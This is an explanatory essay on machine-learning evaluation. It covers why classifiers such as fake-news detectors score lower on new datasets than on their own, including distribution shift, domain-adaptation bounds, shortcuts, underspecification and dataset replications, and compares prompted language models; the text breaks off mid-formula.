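# Why classifiers score higher on their own datasets than on new ones, and whether prompted language models do better

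## What a dataset score measures

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or news articles into real and fake. Its developers usually report its quality as one number, such as the share of correct answers on a collection of items that people have already labelled. The same program usually scores lower on a new collection that someone else has gathered for the same task. For example, *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection* (Dell’Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues, 2026) tested DeBERTa, a model trained on one fake-news collection at a time, and found a median score of 0.865 (out of 1) on unseen items from the same collection and 0.535 on the other collections. Qwen3-32B, a language model given only written instructions, scored 0.77 in both settings. To understand why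 trained classifiers lose so much, and whether language models that work from instructions really lose less, we need to know what the score on the original collection measures.

### Datasets and splits

A dataset is a collection of labelled items, shaped by its makers' choice of sources, period, sampling method and labelling rule. Among the ten datasets that Dell'Oglio and colleagues used, one holds social media posts about Covid-19 from 2020 and another holds short political statements from 2007 to 2016. The largest, Isot, has 44,271 articles, of which a little over half are fake. The smallest, Horne, has 326, of which 38% are fake. Neither percentage measures how common fake news is in the world, because the collectors set it. The labels can also depend on a choice. The political statements come with six grades of truthfulness, so sorting them into two classes requires a cutoff. In this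 case, "barely true" was counted as fake and "half true" as real.

Much of this is invisible to a person who downloads the finished file. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document in which its makers state, among other things, where the items came from, over what period they collected them, how they sampled and labelled them, and how they recommend dividing them into training and test sets. Their reason was that a model is unlikely to do well in use if the conditions there do not match its training and test data.

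Developers usually test a classifier by dividing one dataset at random. They typically put 60% of the items into a training set, from which the classifier learns; 20% into a validation set, which they use to compare settings; and 20% into a test set, which they leave alone until the end. They often stratify the division so that each part has the same proportion of each class. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), scores on shared test sets have become the dominant way of evaluating models, to the point that researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier score.

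A classifier could do perfectly on its training items by memorising them, so its error there is a biased estimate of its error on anything else. Held-out test items avoid this problem because they had no influence on the classifier. Once training is over, the classifier is fixed, and the textbook chapter *Generalization* describes finding its error rate on the test set as a problem of estimating a mean.

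The test score estimates a classifier's average performance on the population that the dataset's makers sampled. With a random split, the training and test sets share the same sources, months, topics and labellers. Suppose that all the real articles in a dataset came from one news agency and open with its dateline. A classifier that has learned to look for the dateline will score well on the test set, because the real articles there open with it too. It will fail on real articles from other outlets, and nothing in the test score would show this.

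The effect also occurs without an obvious cue such as a dateline. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) compared random splits with freshly gathered samples for seven language tasks and found that the random splits consistently underestimated the error on new items. In one task, the model had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. BERT, a neural network for text that Google released in 2018, made 80% fewer errors than random guessing on the random split, but only 45% fewer on average across five new samples from the same domain. Some researchers therefore split their data by date instead. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (2023) trained detectors on the earliest 80% of articles and tested them on the latest 20%. The two parts then cover different periods, but they still share the same sources and labelling rule.

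The in-dataset score is a classifier's performance on held-out items from the same dataset as its training items. The cross-dataset score is its performance on a dataset not used in training or tuning.

### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A trained classifier is a model whose parameters somebody fitted to labelled examples of the task. The simplest one in common use is logistic regression on word counts. It represents a text as a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ, one for each word in the vocabulary, each giving how often the word occurs (usually with a discount for words that occur everywhere). It then computes

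P(fake | text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)).

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that make the labels of the training items most probable. A word that appears mostly in fake items gets a positive weight, whatever the reason. Word order has no effect.

An encoder such as BERT is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers. Before any training on labelled examples, its developers train it to fill in hidden words in a very large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then adds a small output layer for the classes and adjusts the parameters of the whole network on the labelled examples. DeBERTa is a later model of the same family.

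A linear probe classifies items from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes internally at some layer. The researcher runs each item through the model, records the activations and fits a logistic regression to them instead of to word counts. This leaves the language model unchanged, but the probe's parameters are learned from labelled examples, so it belongs with the trained classifiers. A large language model fine-tuned on the task belongs there for the same reason.

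A prompted model is a language model that is given a task in words, with its parameters unchanged. For example, the prompt might contain an article and an instruction to answer "real" or "fake". Prompting is zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot when it contains a few. Few-shot examples affect the model's answer only while they are in the prompt.

The distinction between the two kinds is less sharp than the definitions suggest, because people commonly try several prompt wordings and keep the one that does best on labelled items. Dell'Oglio and colleagues compared three templates in this way on each dataset's validation items. Choosing among three templates can tailor a classifier to a dataset's peculiarities far less than fitting millions of parameters can, but the choice still depends partly on the dataset.

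### The metrics

Suppose a test set has 100 items, and 40 are positive, meaning they belong to the class the classifier is meant to detect (fake articles, say). The classifier flags 45 items as positive, 36 of them correctly. That leaves 9 false alarms, 4 positives that it missed, and 51 negatives that it correctly left unflagged.

| Metric | What it is | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers as a share of all items | (36 + 51) / 100 = 87% |
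| Precision | right flags as a share of all flags | 36 / 45 = 0.80 |
| Recall | positives found as a share of all positives | 36 / 40 = 0.90 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / (0.80 + 0.90) = 0.85 |
| Macro-F1 | average of the F1 scores of the classes | (0.85 + 0.89) / 2 = 0.87 |

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Macro-F1 also requires repeating the calculation with the negatives as the class to find. The classifier left 55 items unflagged, including 51 of the 60 actual negatives, so for this class its precision is 0.93 (51/55), its recall is 0.85 (51/60) and its F1 is 0.89.

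F1 and macro-F1 differ little here but can differ greatly elsewhere. A useless classifier that flags all 100 items has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.57, which could be mistaken for modest performance. Its macro-F1 is only 0.29 because its F1 on the negatives is zero. A score labeled only "F1" in a results table may be either measure.

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs more than these counts. Most classifiers compute a score for each item and flag those above some threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can stay high on a new dataset while accuracy falls sharply, if the classifier still ranks items well but the old threshold no longer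 suits the new scores. AUC also requires a graded score. A prompted model that answers with a single word doesn't provide one unless the evaluator uses the probability the model assigned to that word.

### How two datasets can differ

In statistical terms, a dataset is a set of draws from a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is the item and y its label. The in-dataset score estimates performance under that dataset's own P. Distribution shift is any difference between the P of the data used to fit or test a model and the P of the data the model is later used on. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x)P(y | x) or as P(y)P(x | y), and each standard kind of shift corresponds to a change in one of these factors. The definitions below follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* by Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), who wrote it partly out of frustration that the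 literature used the same name for different things.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. New topics are the standard example, as when a detector trained on election stories is applied to stories about a pandemic, though any given story would get the same label in either dataset. The shift would not hurt a classifier that had learned P(y | x) for every x, but real classifiers approximate it where they had training items and extrapolate elsewhere. This kind of shift is more or less permanent for misinformation because, as *Yesterday's News* points out, the material changes much faster than moderators can label it.

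Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For instance, positives may become rarer but look the same as before. The classifier in the worked case found 90% of the positives and wrongly flagged 15% of the negatives. If those rates hold on 1,000 items of which only 100 are positive, it makes 90 correct flags and 135 wrong ones, so precision falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and F1 from 0.85 to 0.55. Accuracy barely changes (85.5%), and AUC stays the same. A reader who saw only the two F1 scores might conclude that the classifier had failed to generalise, even though its error rate on each class is unchanged.

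Concept shift is a change in P(y | x): the same item now has a different label. It is usually called annotation shift when the cause is that two teams of labellers follow different rules. For example, satirical articles count as real in the Horne dataset as Dell’Oglio and colleagues used it. The Labeled Unreliable News dataset classes satire, hoaxes and propaganda as unreliable news, and both *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* and *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) count all three as fake. A classifier that had mastered the first rule would get every satirical item wrong under the second. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the second dataset reverses every label. No improvement in the classifier can close this kind of gap, because the two datasets define the correct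 label differently.

Between datasets from different teams, P(x) and P(y | x) usually seem to change together, since a new team tends to bring new sources, a new period and its own labelling rule. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought this case less common than the other kinds of shift, and so hard that they called it impossible to solve for the time being. A drop from an in-dataset to a cross-dataset score is the joint effect of the changes in sources, period and labelling, and the drop alone is not enough to work out how much each contributed.

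### Level, gap and spread

People who call a classifier reliable on new data may mean any of three quantities. Level is how high it scores on datasets it was not trained on. The generalisation gap is its in-dataset score minus its cross-dataset score. Spread is how much its score varies between datasets, expressed as a range or a standard deviation. Each of the three invented classifiers below does well on two of these measures and poorly on the third.

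| | In-dataset score | Scores on three new datasets | Level (mean) | Gap | Spread (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.95 | 0.78, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Classifier B | 0.62 | 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Classifier C | 0.80 | 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Classifier A has the largest gap between its score on its own dataset and its scores on new ones, but it is still the best choice for most purposes because its scores on new datasets are high and consistent. Classifier B's score barely drops on new datasets, but it was low to begin with. Classifier C has no gap on average, but its scores vary so much that its user can't predict whether it will score 0.95 or 0.65 on the next dataset.

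The gap is also hard to interpret for zero-shot models. A trained classifier has a home dataset, the one that supplied its training items, and the gap measures how much its score drops on other datasets. A zero-shot model has no home dataset, except to the extent that somebody chose its prompt using one. Its scores will differ between datasets because some are harder than others, but if one averages over the same datasets on both sides of the subtraction, the gap is near zero by construction. A small gap is therefore much weaker evidence in favour of a zero-shot model than of a trained one, and it is more informative to compare the level and spread of their scores on data that neither has seen.

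## What theory says a held-out score can and cannot guarantee

A held-out score carries a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a classifier gets some share of m test items wrong. Its true error is the share it would get wrong over endless further items drawn in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed limits, bounds the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

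P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2m), which is 0.043 for 1,000 items. A classifier with 90% accuracy on 1,000 test items therefore has, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy between 85.7% and 94.3%. The size of the classifier and the way its developers trained it make no difference. The number of test items does. A fifth of the Isot dataset is about 8,850 articles, for which the margin is 1.4 points, while a fifth of the Horne dataset is 65 articles, for which it is 17 points. (The inequality covers accuracy, which is an average over items. F1 and AUC are not simple averages and need other methods.)

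The guarantee holds only if the test items are drawn independently, they come from the distribution the user cares about, and nobody used them to choose the model. Independence fails more often than one might think. If 1,000 posts are near-copies of 50 rumours, they provide little more information than 50 independent posts would, and the margin is closer to 19 points.

Choosing a model by its score on the test items also makes that score less reliable, though the effect seems to be limited. If a developer fixes 100 models in advance, tests them all and reports the best, the margin of error has to hold for all 100 at once, which widens it from 4.3 points to 6.4. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) observes that in practice analysts look at earlier results, adjust their parameters and reuse the same data. The worst-case error is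 then much larger, but it seems to be rare. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) starts from the finding that models with better scores on a much-used test set were also better on a new one, even though their developers had had more time to adapt them to the old one.

A change of dataset breaks the requirement that the test items come from the distribution of interest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out test as a kind of contract that covers only future data from the training distribution. A larger test set only narrows the confidence interval around the score on that distribution, which may differ from the score on the distribution of interest.

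### A bound on the error elsewhere

Any guarantee about a second dataset needs some assumption that links it to the first. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the distribution that supplied the labelled training items the source, S, and the one where the classifier will work the target, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

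ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ.

Here h is the classifier, ε_S(h) is its error on the source, and ε_T(h) is its error on the target. H is the class of classifiers under consideration, such as all logistic regressions on a given vocabulary.

The middle term, half the HΔH-divergence, measures how much the source and target distributions differ, using disagreements between classifiers in H. Two classifiers may disagree more often on items from one distribution than on items from the other. Half the divergence is the largest difference between these two disagreement rates for any pair of classifiers in H, so it lies between 0 and 1.

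The last term, λ, is the sum of the source error and target error of the best joint classifier, which is the classifier in H with the lowest such sum. λ is large when the two datasets follow conflicting labelling rules. Suppose the same satirical articles made up 30% of both datasets, and one team labelled them real and the other fake. Every classifier would be wrong about each satirical article in one dataset or the other, so λ would be at least 0.30.

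The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. Whenever h is wrong on a target item, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. They can disagree on a source item only if at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

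A developer can estimate the source error from labelled source items, and the divergence from unlabelled items in both datasets. To estimate the divergence, the developer marks each item with the dataset it came from and trains a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If this classifier misclassifies 10% of the items from each dataset, a simpler relative of the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is zero.

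λ can't be estimated from unlabelled data, because it includes an error on the target, which takes target labels to measure. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ well wouldn't need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon product reviews, they assumed that λ was negligible. That seems fair for reviews, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. It seems much less safe for fake news, where the labelling rules differ between datasets.

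The bound is usually too loose to be useful as a numerical limit on the target error. The divergence is a worst case over all pairs of classifiers in H, most of which nobody would deploy. A program could probably tell posts about Covid-19 from political statements of 2007 to 2016 almost without error, which would put half the divergence near 1 and the ceiling on the target error near 100%. In the review experiments, the distance from books or DVDs to apparel was alone well above one half, so the bound allowed an error rate above 50%. The estimate of the divergence, which comes from training a classifier to separate the datasets, is also a lower limit, while the theorem needs an upper one. Even so, the more distant product categories did produce higher errors on apparel, so the divergence indicated which source would transfer worse, though not how large the error would be.

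Later work has not fully solved the problem. In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 bounds of this type. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without target labels, even under favourable assumptions, and none of the original papers had computed the value of a whole bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, that they had set up to suit the theory. All four exceeded 100% error. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis. Most of the theory also still assumes that source and target each stay fixed while the data arrive, as *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, and this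 is hardly true of news or spam.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no better proof or training method can remove the need for either λ or the divergence when the method has only labelled source items and unlabelled target items.

Their simplest construction uses points on a line, numbered in order. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target only the even-numbered ones. H contains the classifiers that cut the line at one place. The source and target points alternate so closely that these classifiers can barely separate them, so the divergence is tiny. The target points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1. A learning method receives the same data in both cases, and collecting more data of the same kinds doesn't help. Whatever classifier it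 returns, the target errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

Covariate shift holds in both worlds. No point occurs in both datasets, so none has two labels, and P(y | x) hasn't changed. Similarly, two collections of news articles may have no articles in common, and the assumption that identical items keep their labels then rules out almost nothing. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) makes the related point that where the source has no items, its labelling rule could be anything, so the size of the change in the rule is not well defined.

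A classifier will transfer if the divergence between the source and target data is small and λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier achieves on both, is also small. The covariate shift assumption can't replace either condition. If the divergence is large, a learner can still fail badly even when a good joint classifier exists, because nothing in the source data identifies which of several good source classifiers also works on the target.

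The same paper examines a popular remedy, giving more weight to training items that resemble the target data. This cuts the target error from 100% to almost zero in one example, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in another. The two examples differ only in their target labels, so a developer without those labels can't tell which case applies. Another remedy is to train a network to represent both datasets alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the network does this and has a low source error, but its target error is still high.

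Transfer can still work, but these results mean that every estimate of performance on unlabelled new data rests on an assumption, stated or not. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) state theirs in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source items and to disagree with it as much as possible on target items. If the first classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does, its target error is at most its source error plus that rise in disagreement, with a margin for sampling. On a range of image datasets, this bound almost always held and stayed informative even where accuracy had fallen by as much as 70%. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tightened it by no longer rewarding the critic for disagreeing about target items that resemble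 source items. In practice, both methods assume that the same labelling rule applies to both datasets, so they would not detect the problem with the satirical articles.

### How selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose half of all articles are fake and a classifier can use two cues. Cue A, perhaps whether other outlets confirm the story, gives the right label 80% of the time, both in the dataset and elsewhere. Cue B, perhaps a news agency's dateline, is right 98% of the time in the dataset and 50% elsewhere. B is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not for the task in general.

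| Classifier | Accuracy in the dataset | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 80% | 80% |
| Follows B | 98% | 50% |
| Logistic regression on both | 98% | 50% |

A developer who picks the classifier with the best in-dataset score will pick B, which performs worse everywhere else. The 18-point gap is far larger than the sampling error on 1,000 items, so a bigger test set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

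Giving the classifier both cues doesn't help either. If A and B make independent mistakes, then when they conflict on an item from the dataset, B is right about 92% of the time (odds of 49 to 4). Logistic regression therefore follows B in every conflict and makes the same decisions it would make without A. Following B is the best policy within the dataset, as the test set confirms, so this isn't a defect of logistic regression. Following A is better only when more than 37.5% of incoming items are of the kind found outside the dataset.

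The bound of Ben-David and colleagues doesn't help the developer choose the better classifier. If H contains just the two single-cue classifiers, they disagree on 21.2% of items in the dataset and 50% elsewhere, so half the divergence is 0.288. The best joint classifier is A, with λ = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The ceiling on the error elsewhere is then 89% for A and 71% for B. Both ceilings are valid, since the true errors are 20% and 50%, but they rank B ahead of A even though B does worse elsewhere. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier in H, so the bound can only rank classifiers by their error on the dataset. According to *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020), rankings do carry over when the divergence is small, but it is not small here.

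Real shortcuts can be as ordinary as the invented one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

### A change in prevalence alone

Theory gives a much more exact answer for label shift, which leaves a classifier's recall and its specificity (the share of negatives that it correctly leaves unflagged) where they were. With prevalence π, the share of items that are positive,

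precision = recall × π / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

On a balanced test set of 10,000 items, a classifier with 90% recall and 95% specificity correctly flags 4,500 of the 5,000 positives and wrongly flags 250 of the 5,000 negatives, so its precision is 94.7%. In 10,000 items from a stream where 1% are positive, the same classifier correctly flags 90 of the 100 positives and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 negatives, so its precision falls to 15.4%.

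Accuracy meanwhile rises from 92.5% to just under 95%, because nearly all of the data is now negative and the classifier is slightly better on negatives. A program that never flagged anything would score 99%. The general bound relies on a measure of the shift's size, which is far less useful here than knowing what kind of shift has happened. The classifier flags 47.5% of the balanced set and about 6% of the stream. If H also contains the program that never flags anything, that difference alone makes half the divergence at least 0.41 and puts the ceiling on the error at about 49% or higher, when the true error is about 5%.

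By the same formula, the developer would need a specificity of about 99.1% for half of the flags to be right at 1% prevalence with the same recall. But the calculation depends on P(x | y) staying the same. Negatives in a live stream may well be more varied than those the dataset's makers collected, and if specificity fell from 95% to 90%, precision would fall again, to about 8%.

### Classifiers that tie on the test set

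In the two-cue example, B won because it was the better predictor in the dataset. Suppose instead that A is right 98% of the time everywhere. The classifier that uses A and the one that uses B now both score 98% in the dataset, so the developer can't tell from the test score which to prefer. Elsewhere, the one that uses A still scores 98%, while the one that uses B drops to 50%.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Which model it returns can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets both the network's initial parameters and the other random choices in training. They illustrate this with a simple epidemic model. Early case counts determine only how fast infections grow, which depends on both how easily the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious.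 Many combinations of the two fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak differ by orders of magnitude.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on the ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

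They found the same pattern in text. They fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, and on the standard test every version's correlation with human judgements was between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between each version's association of occupations with men or women and American employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. All did about equally well on British patients, but their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on non-British patients (a rank correlation of 0.135).

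Underspecification explains why models that look the same behave differently on new data, but it explains less of the average fall. All fifty image classifiers lost roughly 56 points on the pixelated images, with a spread of only 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.2 points. Most of the loss in these image tests was common to every run, so retraining with another seed would not have avoided it.

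### What follows for a prompted model

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a prompted model as it does to any other. If nobody used a dataset to write or choose the prompt, the model's score on it has no selection bias, provided the test items were not in the model's training text, which is a separate problem. Choosing among a few prompts widens the margin of error only slightly. With three templates, as in the comparison by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, the margin for 1,000 items grows from 4.3 to 4.9 percentage points, even if the developer uses the test items to choose among them.

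The larger difference is in how shortcuts arise. Training a classifier on a dataset favors whatever lowers the error there, and cue B lowers it most. A prompt written in advance can't have been influenced by B in that dataset. The prompted model may still rely on datelines if they went with reliable news in the text its developers trained it on, and it would then fail on the same articles as the trained classifier. But there is no reason to expect it to make fewest mistakes on the dataset tested first. The average gap between its scores on that dataset and on new ones should therefore be near zero, as long as the datasets are like random draws from one pool.

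The bound of Ben-David and colleagues gives no information about the target error of a single fixed prompt. H then contains only one classifier, which never disagrees with itself, so the divergence is zero. That classifier is also the best joint classifier, so λ is its source error plus its target error. The bound reduces to the claim that the target error is no greater than itself plus twice the source error.

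A prompt can get around a conflict between labelling rules. λ is large for the satirical articles because one unchanged classifier has to match both teams' labels. A user who knows the new rule can write it into the prompt, which in effect gives each dataset its own classifier without retraining, provided the model follows the rule. Prompting does not change how prevalence affects precision. A prompted model with 90% recall and 95% specificity also has a precision of 15.4% when 1% of items are positive.

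A prompted model's score on one dataset also doesn't guarantee its score on the next. Its true accuracy could be 65% on one dataset and 95% on another. Testing it on 1,000 items from each would measure both figures to within 4.3 points, and neither interval would come close to the other figure. For predicting accuracy on a new dataset, those 2,000 items are a sample of only two, so a useful interval has to be calculated over datasets.

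## New test sets built to match the old ones

The smallest realistic change of dataset is to repeat the original collection procedure with the same sources and labelling rule, but with new items and different people gathering them. The drop in a classifier's score on the new dataset is a rough minimum for the drop on a dataset that another team designed for its own purposes.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

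In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to match those of two image collections. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, the team drew new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from, and matched the keywords behind each class. Two of the researchers then labelled the pictures using the original instructions. For ImageNet, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw 48 candidates at a time and marked those that showed a given class.

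At least ten workers judged each ImageNet candidate. The share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how plainly the picture shows its class. The makers of ImageNet had kept only pictures that a convincing majority of workers selected, so the team chose new pictures with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the old ones. The team measured that distribution by mixing some of the original pictures into the workers' tasks. The new test sets held 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

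Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model went from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 10,000 pictures is at most one point.

One suspect was overfitting through repeated use of the test sets, on which researchers had compared models for almost ten years. The other suspect was some difference between the old and new pictures that had survived the effort to match them. The two explanations predict different patterns across models. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test set, so under overfitting, each further point gained there should bring less and less on the new one. The opposite happened. The order of the models hardly changed, and the scores followed these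 lines (in per cent):

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. This is strong evidence against overfitting in which gains on the old test set fail to carry over to new data. It doesn't rule out overfitting that causes about the same drop in every model's score, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge. Detecting that would require unused items from the same draw as the old test set, and nobody had set any aside.

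The team's own evidence suggested that the choice of pictures contributed to the lower scores. They assembled two more ImageNet test sets with clearer pictures from the same pool of Flickr candidates.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
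| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked the labels in all three sets by hand. Still, changing one selection rule moved the average accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the spread across nearly all the neural networks in the study.

### A bias in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new test set's selection frequencies were not accurately matched to ImageNet's. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture. The Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture that seven of ten workers selected is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same count to be an unclear one whose count was high by chance. Matching the observed frequencies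 produces a test set whose true frequencies are too low, even though no individual estimate is biased.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model in which α and β describe the distribution of true frequencies in the pool. With n workers per picture, a share n / (n + α + β) of the new test set follows ImageNet's distribution, and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. If α = β = 2, using ten workers per picture leaves 29% of the new test set no clearer than the pool, and using forty leaves 9%.

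Engstrom and colleagues then had forty workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. The new pictures had seemed slightly clearer than the originals in the first study, but now appeared noticeably less clear. The first study's raw data also fit this account. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

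To correct for the bias, they reweighted the new pictures to match the old ones in true selection frequency. With the uncorrected forty-worker frequencies, the average drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even forty workers left some noise in the frequencies, and two statistical corrections for it gave drops of 4.6 and 3.6 (± 1.5) points. By the last estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points came from the new pictures being less recognisable.

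The remaining 3.6 points could have several causes. The correction ignores that some workers select more readily than others, so the bias may explain more of the gap. The original pictures also passed two rounds of judging, years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones passed only the second. The rest could also be a real shift in the data, or overfitting. The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01 (± 0.09), so there is no longer evidence that better models lose less, though there is still no sign of diminishing returns.

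Engstrom and colleagues' correction attributes most of the ImageNet drop to the new pictures being harder. The classifiers still get fewer of the new pictures right, but harder items can lower any classifier's score, including that of one nobody fitted to the old dataset, so a drop of this kind is not a reason to prefer prompted models. The correction does not apply to the CIFAR-10 result, because that replication did not match selection frequencies. There, people did about as well on the new pictures that were hardest for the models as on the original pictures, which suggests that those new pictures were harder only for the models.

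### New questions for SQuAD

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) did the same for text, and then varied the source of the passages. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) pairs Wikipedia passages with questions whose answers are stretches of the passage. The F1 score here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and a human one. The team collected new questions on Wikipedia articles from the same list as the originals, New York Times articles, posts from the discussion site Reddit, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths and gave workers the same instructions and software throughout.

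They ran more than 100 models from the public SQuAD leaderboard on all four sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions per set themselves, after practising on 500.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop in F1, models | Drop in F1, humans | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

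The models scored almost as well on new Wikipedia passages, so SQuAD's test score was a fair estimate of performance on similar passages. The slope of 0.92 means that better models lost slightly more. BiDAF, an older network, lost 0.7 points, and XLNet, the leader, lost 2.7. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, but the human answerers, who had never tuned anything on the test set, started at the same score as XLNet, 95.1, and also lost 2.7 points. Slightly harder questions seem at least as likely an explanation.

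On Reddit and Amazon, the models' scores fell far more than the humans' did, so harder questions can't be the main cause there. The labelling procedure can't be the cause either, because it didn't change. This makes the SQuAD result easier to interpret than a drop between two fake-news collections, where several things change at once. It is less clear which features of the text hurt the models. Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, by how far the question's grammar differed from the passage's, and by the reasoning required. For each grouping, they predicted each model's new score from the new mix of questions. The predictions based on answer type and grammar explained a small part of the drop, and the one based on reasoning explained virtually none of it.

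### Effective robustness

In all these replications, a model's old score largely predicts its new one. A high score on new data may therefore show only that the model was good to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed to subtract what the old score predicts. They define a model's effective robustness as

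ρ = acc_new − β(acc_old),

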